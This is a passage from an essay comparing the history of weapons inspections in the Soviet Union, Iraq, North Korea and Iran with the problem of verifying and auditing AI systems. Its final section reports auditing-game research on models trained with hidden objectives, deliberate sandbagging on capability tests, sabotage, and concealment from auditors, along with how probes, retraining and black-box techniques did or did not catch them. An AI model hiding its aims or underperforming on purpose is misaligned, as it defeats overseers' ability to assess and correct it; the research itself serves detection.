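The Soviet case also began with a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad. In 1989 he defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. Until then, Western suspicion had centred on military laboratories such as the one in Sverdlovsk. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of the institutes.

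The hosts had plenty of time to prepare. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy head who escorted the visitors, moved to the United States the following year and later described the preparations in a memoir. Staff removed incriminating equipment and rehearsed explanations about vaccines, and managers planned long speeches and meals to use up the visitors' time. In one dark test chamber, the hosts said the light bulb had burned out. When a visitor took out a torch, an official tried to stop him from using it.

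At the Vector institute in Siberia, a technician told David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, that the laboratory was working with smallpox, but senior staff contradicted this. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus, and Vector was not one of them.

The visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, on a scale that made little sense for vaccines, but they did not see a weapon. A team without Pasechnik's account could have seen the same rooms and accepted the explanation, because fermenters have many innocent uses. The visits were useful because they made the specialists more certain of a programme they already knew about.

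In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open any non-military biological site to visits, with sampling and interviews. Visits to military laboratories were supposed to follow. In return for access to Russian sites, Russian teams toured American and British ones, including plants of the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of these plants, in Indiana, to produce anthrax during the Second World War, and the Russians treated that history as grounds for suspicion. The three governments could not agree on equal terms for visits to military sites. The non-military visits stopped in 1994, and Russia never opened its military laboratories, where the most important evidence was likely to be.

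In both Iraq and the Soviet Union, someone who knew the programme told the inspectors where to look or what they were looking at. An auditor with full access to a model's weights may likewise need internal logs, interviews with engineers and whistleblowers to know what to test for.

### North Korea's plutonium

Before 1992, the IAEA's inspections in North Korea covered a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon. A broader agreement that took effect that year required North Korea to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors could now visit the other declared facilities at Yongbyon, including a huge building that North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory but that was a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990.

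Inspectors asked to wipe some surfaces, and the North Koreans agreed although no rule then required it. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, says in the PNNL interviews that the North Koreans did not know how powerful the method was. The IAEA had only just acquired it because of Iraq.

The method can check a declared history because one isotope of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, which the separation process removes. The amount of americium in a sample therefore indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to several separations over a period of years. The plutonium that North Korea presented also didn't match the traces in its waste.

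North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared, and its nuclear waste would have helped to show how much. American satellite images showed a site in North Korea that looked like a nuclear waste store in Iraq. Both were of Soviet design. Later images showed that the North Koreans had covered the site with earth and planted trees. In February 1993, after its board had seen the images, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the site.

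North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plant but postponed the dispute over its past operation. Inspectors never got into the waste store. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The inspectors in North Korea used methods that worked very well and detected the discrepancy within months. They had a legal right to investigate it but no way to make North Korea comply. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the IAEA has effectively forfeited special inspections by hardly using them in about 50 years, and lists only two exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Each year without a special inspection makes the next request look more like an accusation, which probably helps explain why the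 agency never asked for one in Syria. An AI regulator with the power to demand a model's weights may face the same difficulty if it saves that power for emergencies.

### A refitted workshop and a plant in a mountain

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then took an interest in Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never handled nuclear material. Inspectors visited in the spring of 2003, but Iran would not let them take samples until August. By then workers had extensively refitted the building.

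The swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium, which are too small to see and can survive in cracks and dust after a room is repainted and refloored. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The samples had shown that Iran's story was incomplete, but not where all the particles came from. Iran said that the more highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and later evidence largely supported this.

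Iran refused to allow sampling at Kalaye for a few months, but its story about the site was still disproved. It had more success hiding a whole site. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, and that their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Inspectors went there in October, years after construction had begun.

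Inspectors lacked a right to early notice of Fordow. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state had to describe a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a state could build nearly the whole plant in secret without breaking this rule. In 1992 the agency began asking states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but said in 2007 that it had returned to the old one. Under the old rule, its announcement of Fordow was early. The IAEA answered that a state cannot drop the new rule on its own. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, so inspectors had fewer ways to look for undeclared plants.

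### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran stopped applying the protocol again in February 2021, after a second period of wider access. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. After that, the IAEA could still count the centrifuges running in declared plants but could not determine how many others Iran had made.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The inspectors left the country. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that they have never seen the Isfahan plant and that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was or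 whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran took no steps to carry it out. IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the strikes had not hit. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped a second time.

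Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and mid-September. In late June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors would return more widely, but they did not. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), the European Union complained that Iran had allowed no inspections in the period before the board's September meeting.

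At that meeting the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). It had repeatedly delayed doing so since June 2025 to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government (2026). The complaint concerned old samples as well as current access. *Nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Associated Press, 2026) describes uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003.

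The most urgent question is what happened to Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms and estimated the rest from records. They should normally check such material every month, but by the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting they had not seen it for 17 months. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, quotes four Western governments saying the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge".

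The IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

Reopening the sites would not fully close the gap in inspectors' knowledge. If inspectors returned and found 397 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 44 had been lost under rubble or hidden. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that the whole stockpile could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, so 44 kilograms is about one bomb's worth. To find out what happened to it, inspectors would need to dig through the ruins, take samples, read the plants' records and interview the people who moved the containers, much as they did in Iraq. Similarly, if a monitor loses track of an AI data centre's chips for six months, inspectors can count the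 chips on a later visit but cannot establish what the chips computed in the meantime.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack again. That month Iran also raised concerns about the confidentiality of the agency's work after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Mohammad Eslami later ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites until the agency condemns the strikes, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). The IAEA replies that Iran's obligations still apply and that no technical obstacle prevents a return. Iran is responsible for keeping the inspectors out now, but the bombing ended the regular inspections that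 were still going on in June 2025.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Saddam Hussein kept them out for four years. They returned in November 2002 with the power to go anywhere. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indications" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

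The American and British governments did not accept this and invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, a large team overseen by the CIA, then searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had made no coordinated effort to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. A 2005 presidential commission report, quoted by NTI, found that American intelligence had been "almost completely wrong" about the programme. Kelley, who took part in the Iraq inspections, goes further than ElBaradei and says that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme.

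There were reasons to be sceptical before the war. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and nobody had been there since 1998 to check what it was doing. The IAEA had warned that finding "no indication" of banned activity did not show that none existed. According to NTI, Saddam also encouraged the doubts by exaggerating his weapons capabilities to deter his enemies.

As with the tampered racks, what a government should conclude from an inspection depends on its starting estimate. Suppose inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a revived programme in three months. After a clean report, a government that had been 90% sure of the programme should still have been about 64% sure, while one that started at 50% should have dropped to about 17%. Two governments could therefore read the same accurate report and reach opposite conclusions. For the same reason, a thorough and accurate audit may do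 little to clear a developer that has misled auditors before.

The Americans had to justify their starting estimate of 90%, and inspectors could test some of their reasons directly. The Americans said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA examined the tubes, drawings and purchase records and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. It also determined that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. ElBaradei reported both findings in a speech on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. The findings should have lowered the starting estimate as well as the final one.

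## Why governments and companies have refused inspection

Governments with nothing illegal to hide have turned inspectors away, even though refusing makes a government look guilty. To judge a government's reasons, it helps to ask whether it really stood to lose what it said it would, and whether it let inspectors in once somebody had dealt with that risk.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted such visits in principle, according to the list of documents in the U.S. Department of State's *December 1962*, and offered two or three a year.

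Khrushchev thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had indicated that this would be enough. President Kennedy wrote back that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten, already a large cut from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. The United States later came down to seven, and the Soviet Union stayed at three. According to the notes to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, American diplomats still had instructions in April 1963 to deny, if the Soviets asked, that the United States had ever meant to suggest it would accept two to four.

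Seven inspections a year would have been more useful than three against a country that tested repeatedly, but neither quota would have been much use against a country that cheated once. Suppose seismometers pick up 70 doubtful tremors in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one test site, and three visits would have a 37% chance. If only one of the 70 is a test, the chances drop to 10% and 4%.

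The Soviet Union objected that inspections could be used for espionage. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he did not fully understand this objection and promised to keep inspections separate from other national aims. Khrushchev had grounds for doubt, since American spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union until his forces shot one down in 1960. The fear was probably sincere but negotiable, since the Soviet government would not have offered three visits if it had regarded every inspector as a spy.

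In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer. The treaty signed that summer left out underground tests, the kind that, as Daley points out, required intrusive verification. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. Moscow let American inspectors in only after the Soviet leadership had changed and the inspections had a narrower purpose.

### Inspectors who were spies

Iraq also accused inspectors of spying in the 1990s, and it was largely right. In November 1997 it called the American members of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spies and expelled them. UNSCOM dealt with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons. American officials dismissed the charge.

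In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for about three years. Without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, technicians who were supposed to be working on the commission's remote cameras had hidden equipment in the system that intercepted Iraqi military communications.

UNSCOM also eavesdropped on some Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq moved banned items out of the inspectors' way. This was a reasonable aim, but the services that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same radio traffic could help an air force find their barracks. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included some of those services.

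The accusation was also convenient for Iraq, which obstructed inspectors of every nationality, but a government that is cheating can still raise a true objection.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, most of whose inspectors were on loan from governments, with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. Iraq let the new inspectors in three years later, but by then it was facing an invasion, so the reform deserves little credit. The equipment used to spy on Iraq was inside UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, so replacing human inspectors in an AI data centre with sensors would not remove the fear of espionage unless the host could check what the sensors did.

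### A protocol for germ laboratories

Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the verification measures the convention lacks. By 2001 the members had a 210-page draft that was supposed to let inspectors visit suspected sites without interfering with legitimate industry, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*.

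At the last session, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the draft biological weapons protocol as the basis for a decision, according to *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). Then, on 25 July, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support it. He argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The United States also refused to keep negotiating a protocol of this kind, which Rissanen calls a "double rejection" (*United States Rejects Protocol*, 2001).

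Inspections could be both too weak to catch a cheat and strong enough to expose secrets, as the American position holds. An honest company declares its plant and shows visitors its production methods, while a cheat does the forbidden work in an undeclared building, so most of the burden falls on the honest company.

The national security objection turned out to have some basis. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist or a hostile state could do so unnoticed. The plant supported Mahley's doubts by suggesting that a determined cheat would be hard to find. The United States would also have had trouble explaining the plant to a foreign inspector.

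The argument about business secrets was weaker. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, but chemical companies had faced a similar risk a few years earlier and ended up supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped design its inspections and would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had not joined. Since 1997 inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, and no serious theft of trade secrets has come to light. The drug companies' secrets may have been more sensitive, but the companies also had no comparable reason to seek a compromise.

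James Leonard, who had negotiated the original convention for the United States, disagreed with Mahley. He told Congress that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws, according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The talks might have failed anyway, because China, Iran and some others wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, and Western governments refused.

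Nobody has answered the American objections since. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not say whether inspectors would enter laboratories.

### Chemical inspections on American terms

The United States has also demanded inspections and then found them too intrusive for its own sites. In 1984 Vice President George Bush proposed a chemical weapons treaty that would allow short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. The Soviets accepted the idea in 1987. By 1991 Bush was president, and his government was asking for rules that let inspected countries restrict access more.

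British officials had meanwhile been holding practice inspections at their own military sites. The methods they tested became managed access, which helped keep challenge inspections in the treaty.

The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 with 28 conditions. Along with a law that Congress passed the following year, they set three limits on inspections in the United States:

- **Warrants.** If the owner of a site refuses entry, the government needs a warrant from a judge. A routine inspection takes an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection takes a criminal one, with probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.
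- **Samples.** Nobody may send a sample abroad for analysis, so an American laboratory would test material from an American plant.
- **Presidential refusal.** The president may deny any inspection that could threaten national security.

The warrants address a real constitutional problem. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business owner refused to let them in. The treaty allows for such a requirement, although a judge might want to see evidence that the accusing government would rather keep secret.

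The Constitution did not require the president's veto, however, and the treaty gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The veto has never affected a challenge inspection, because no government has ever requested one. But it set an awkward precedent, since any other country could pass the same law and cite the American one.

### The end of New START

Russia and the United States had carried out 328 inspections under New START when the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022, while the two governments were discussing how to resume, Russia invoked the treaty's clause on temporary exemptions and closed all its sites to inspection. It complained that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases, but the United States replied that nothing was stopping them.

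In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with drones two months earlier. Putin claimed that the Americans had helped with the attacks and said it was absurd for them to then ask to inspect the bases. He also wanted any future count to include British and French nuclear weapons.

Protecting secrets probably had little to do with the refusal. Russia had admitted inspectors to these bases for years, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of the bombers parked outside. But the inspecting country was now arming Russia's enemy. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits while withholding the evidence needed to confirm it.

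New START expired in February 2026. Trump did not try to negotiate a replacement and rejected Putin's offer to keep respecting its limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants the next agreement to include China. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

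Beijing regards equal treatment of such unequal forces as unfair, and it has a point about inspection, because the same visit reveals a larger share of a smaller force. If inspectors learn where 20 launchers are, they have located 20% of a force of 100 but only 2% of a force of 1,000.

China's position may be somewhat flexible. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that in November 2026 President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the two larger powers first make deep cuts. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do.

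### What changed minds

The table sorts the objections and gives a case in which each became easier to deal with.

| Objection | Who raised it | What eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Soviet Union, 1963 | New leaders in the 1980s, and inspections with a narrower purpose |
| Commercial secrecy | West Germany and Japan, over nuclear plants in the 1960s | The United States and Britain offered up their own civilian plants |
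| Constitutional limits | United States, over chemical plants | Warrants |
| Unequal burden | Argentina and Brazil, over nuclear inspections | Civilian governments, and inspection of each other |
| Legitimacy of the inspector | Iraq, 1997 | Inspectors employed by the UN, but mostly the threat of war |

The West Germans and the Japanese feared that IAEA inspectors would steal the secrets of their nuclear industries while their American and British competitors faced no inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. Inspection would expose American and British companies to the same commercial risk, though it would do almost nothing to verify disarmament because both countries openly had nuclear weapons.

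Argentina and Brazil had long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. After civilians replaced the generals in both countries, their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. The IAEA inspects the plants too.

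Reciprocity works best when both sides have similar things to show and to hide. Managed access helps protect secrets, but it does not address a government's objection that the whole arrangement is unfair. Many of the biggest changes came after new leaders took power, which negotiators cannot bring about. Inspectors had their widest legal powers in Iraq after its defeat in war, but guards there still kept them waiting at the gate.

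### Objections to inspecting AI

No government is publicly known to have asked another for the right to inspect its frontier models, so nobody has had to give a formal refusal like Mahley's. Officials have raised the likely objections when discussing other kinds of oversight.

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Both were talking about regulation, but an international inspectorate would be a stronger version of what they opposed. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump proposed to discuss protecting national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations", according to The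 Brandon Sun. The example was the International Criminal Court, but a UN team seeking to inspect an American data centre would probably face similar opposition.

China also appeals to sovereignty, though it is friendlier to the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and supports talks on an international institution under the UN. This suggests Beijing would object less to UN inspectors than to American ones. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing models of any American body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as an awkward diplomatic partner because its assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised.

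Chip inspections could also burden China more than the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would learn how many had got around those restrictions and how far Chinese chips had replaced American ones. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected more controls to follow. Chinese officials who shared that view would probably see chip inspections as a way of enforcing the controls.

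The country leading in frontier AI has a different reason to refuse. Daley points out that if a large lead could become permanent, advance warning of training runs would weaken the leader's advantage. The leader would have little reason to agree to monitoring, though the country behind might welcome it. This problem was less acute with nuclear warheads once each superpower could destroy the other.

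Developers mostly worry about theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing advanced models from American firms on an industrial scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers, which can be used to train a new model, a practice called distillation.

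These complaints support keeping foreign inspectors away from model weights, but distillation needs only black-box access, so a developer can lose some of its work to ordinary customers. Inspectors would add the risk of losing the weights themselves, or methods that the model's answers do not reveal. The fear is clearly sincere. It is also the objection that engineers have the best chance of meeting, with devices that let inspectors run tests without taking the weights or methods away.

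### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue under President Trump. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, though at first only China announced it as a formal result, according to Asia Society.

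On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American trade representative kept chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of the talks.

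Both governments confirmed the AI safety channel within a week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions verification. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

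An alert is a declaration about a single event, so Washington learns something only when Beijing reports an incident. If a year passes without a report, Washington cannot tell whether nothing happened, Chinese officials failed to notice an incident, or they kept quiet about one. The channel may still be valuable in a crisis, when one government wants the other to know that an attack was an accident.

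Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

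The pledge would be very hard to check from a distance. A missile whose launch an officer approved looks the same in flight as one that software launched on its own. To tell them apart, an inspector would need command logs and access to the people on duty, and both militaries would be extremely reluctant to give a rival either. So far the two governments have agreed only on things that require no inspection.

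### Audits under a company's own law

If a country won't accept foreign inspectors, it could inspect its own developers. A domestic regulator does not infringe on national sovereignty, can go to court if a company refuses inspection, and can employ people with security clearances.

American developers already accept some inspection, so the fear of theft does not rule out every inspector. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society. Since April 2024, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release.

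But all of this is voluntary, and many in the industry dislike the idea of classified tests. Some people see even a voluntary review as the start of a licensing system. If Congress required inspections, developers could probably insist on warrants, as chemical companies can.

The larger problem is that a domestic audit mainly reassures the country that carries it out. Beijing has little reason to trust an American agency's report on an American company, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. CAISI's record in 2026 would not convince a sceptic that the agency is independent. In April the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, although an assessment of a Chinese model appeared the next month.

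Foreign auditors would help as observers, but national law can keep them out. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. While such an order is in force, a foreign auditor could not even query the model. Domestic audits may also miss the systems a government builds for its own military, which a rival would most want to know about.

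Western European countries already had a common nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspecting them as well. The Soviet Union objected that this would leave America's allies inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA gained the right to check their findings, partly through its own inspections.

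Daley proposes something comparable for AI. National law would require developers and cloud companies to keep records that reveal any tampering, and a secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of them. This would keep foreigners out of the buildings most of the time, but the secretariat could ask for managed access if the records were inconsistent. The two governments would have to decide in advance whether they would grant it.

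## Experiments that vary an auditor's access to a model

Weapons inspectors rarely learn what they missed. Iraq's activities at Tuwaitha came to light only because it lost a war. AI researchers, by contrast, can run an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model, another looks for it without knowing what it is, and the first then checks the answers. By changing what the auditors may see and do, researchers can measure how much each kind of access helps.

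One would expect auditors with more access to find more. The experiments only partly bear this out.

### A hidden aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim: to get high scores from its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, even where that software had known flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it.

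The winning teams had both white-box access and outside-the-box information, so we can't tell from this apparent win for inspection how much each contributed. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that described the behaviour. A team could read about the flaw by searching for the right words, without examining the network, which is more like seizing papers in Baghdad than swabbing a wall.

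A human team can play such a game only once, so Anthropic later gave the same model to AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI auditor solved the game only 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The keys to winning were a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which turn activity inside the network into something an auditor can read. In one run, an auditor used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it through ordinary chat.

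Anthropic had also used this game while developing the auditors, so the success rates may flatter them.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some capability tests. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging. Including honest models made the game harder, because without them the blue team could have caught every sandbagging model by flagging every model. Two of the three honest models also had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument.

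In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is being honest. The team judged only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three honest models. It also cleared Cedar, which was sandbagging on many of the tests, and called it "the only model that should be deployed". The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging.

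One of the false alarms was Yew, one of the five suspects. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be honest and used for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. An AI tool that read transcripts flagged another honest model because its score of 49.9% was so close to half, which might be a way to avoid attention. As with Iraq in 2003, investigators who started out expecting deception found signs of it in innocent behaviour.

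The probes did better than the transcripts. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and they did not work on Oak, the other sandbagger. The blue team could not establish that the probes were measuring deception, so it largely ignored them, even though this white-box evidence pointed to the right model.

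In the second phase, the team could retrain the models. It trained a model on one test question with a correct worked answer, then ran the test again. One example should teach a weak model very little, but it may be enough to make a sandbagging model show what it can do. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model. But it changed its mind about Oak, which it had judged correctly in the first phase, and finished with two right out of five.

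Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could retrain Oak on them. When Taylor and colleagues retrained Oak on these exercises after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other kinds of task had revealed nothing. Retraining can therefore expose hidden ability only on the kind of task it covers, a bit like inspecting a declared building, which can't reveal what is hidden next door.

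Retraining also produces false alarms. One honest model gained 10 points on a science test after training on a single example. Most models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same moves and the example contained a winning sequence. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor can retrain a model and measure how capable it is, but it is harder to determine whether anyone tried to deceive them.

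Two features of the game weaken it as evidence for white-box access. The blue team used black-box and white-box methods together in the first phase, and there was no separate black-box team to compare it with. The rules also protected the white-box methods by letting the red team train its models to get past black-box checks but not probes, whereas a dishonest developer could train against both.

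How well a model hides what it is doing may matter more than the auditor's access. In an easier trial game, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models from transcripts and accused none of the honest ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to conceal it. A human working with an AI auditor judged all five correctly.

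### When black-box methods won

The largest comparison of auditing tools favours black-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, and ended each one with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

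With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools were all black-box:

- **Text completion (58.0%).** The auditor gives the model raw text without the usual chat format and lets it continue.
- **User sampling (53.2%).** The model writes the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. One model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers began to invent users who worked at Anthropic.
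- **Prefilling (51.6%).** The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to carry on from there.

In all three, a second AI model helped by generating a wide range of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the auditor used them rarely or badly.

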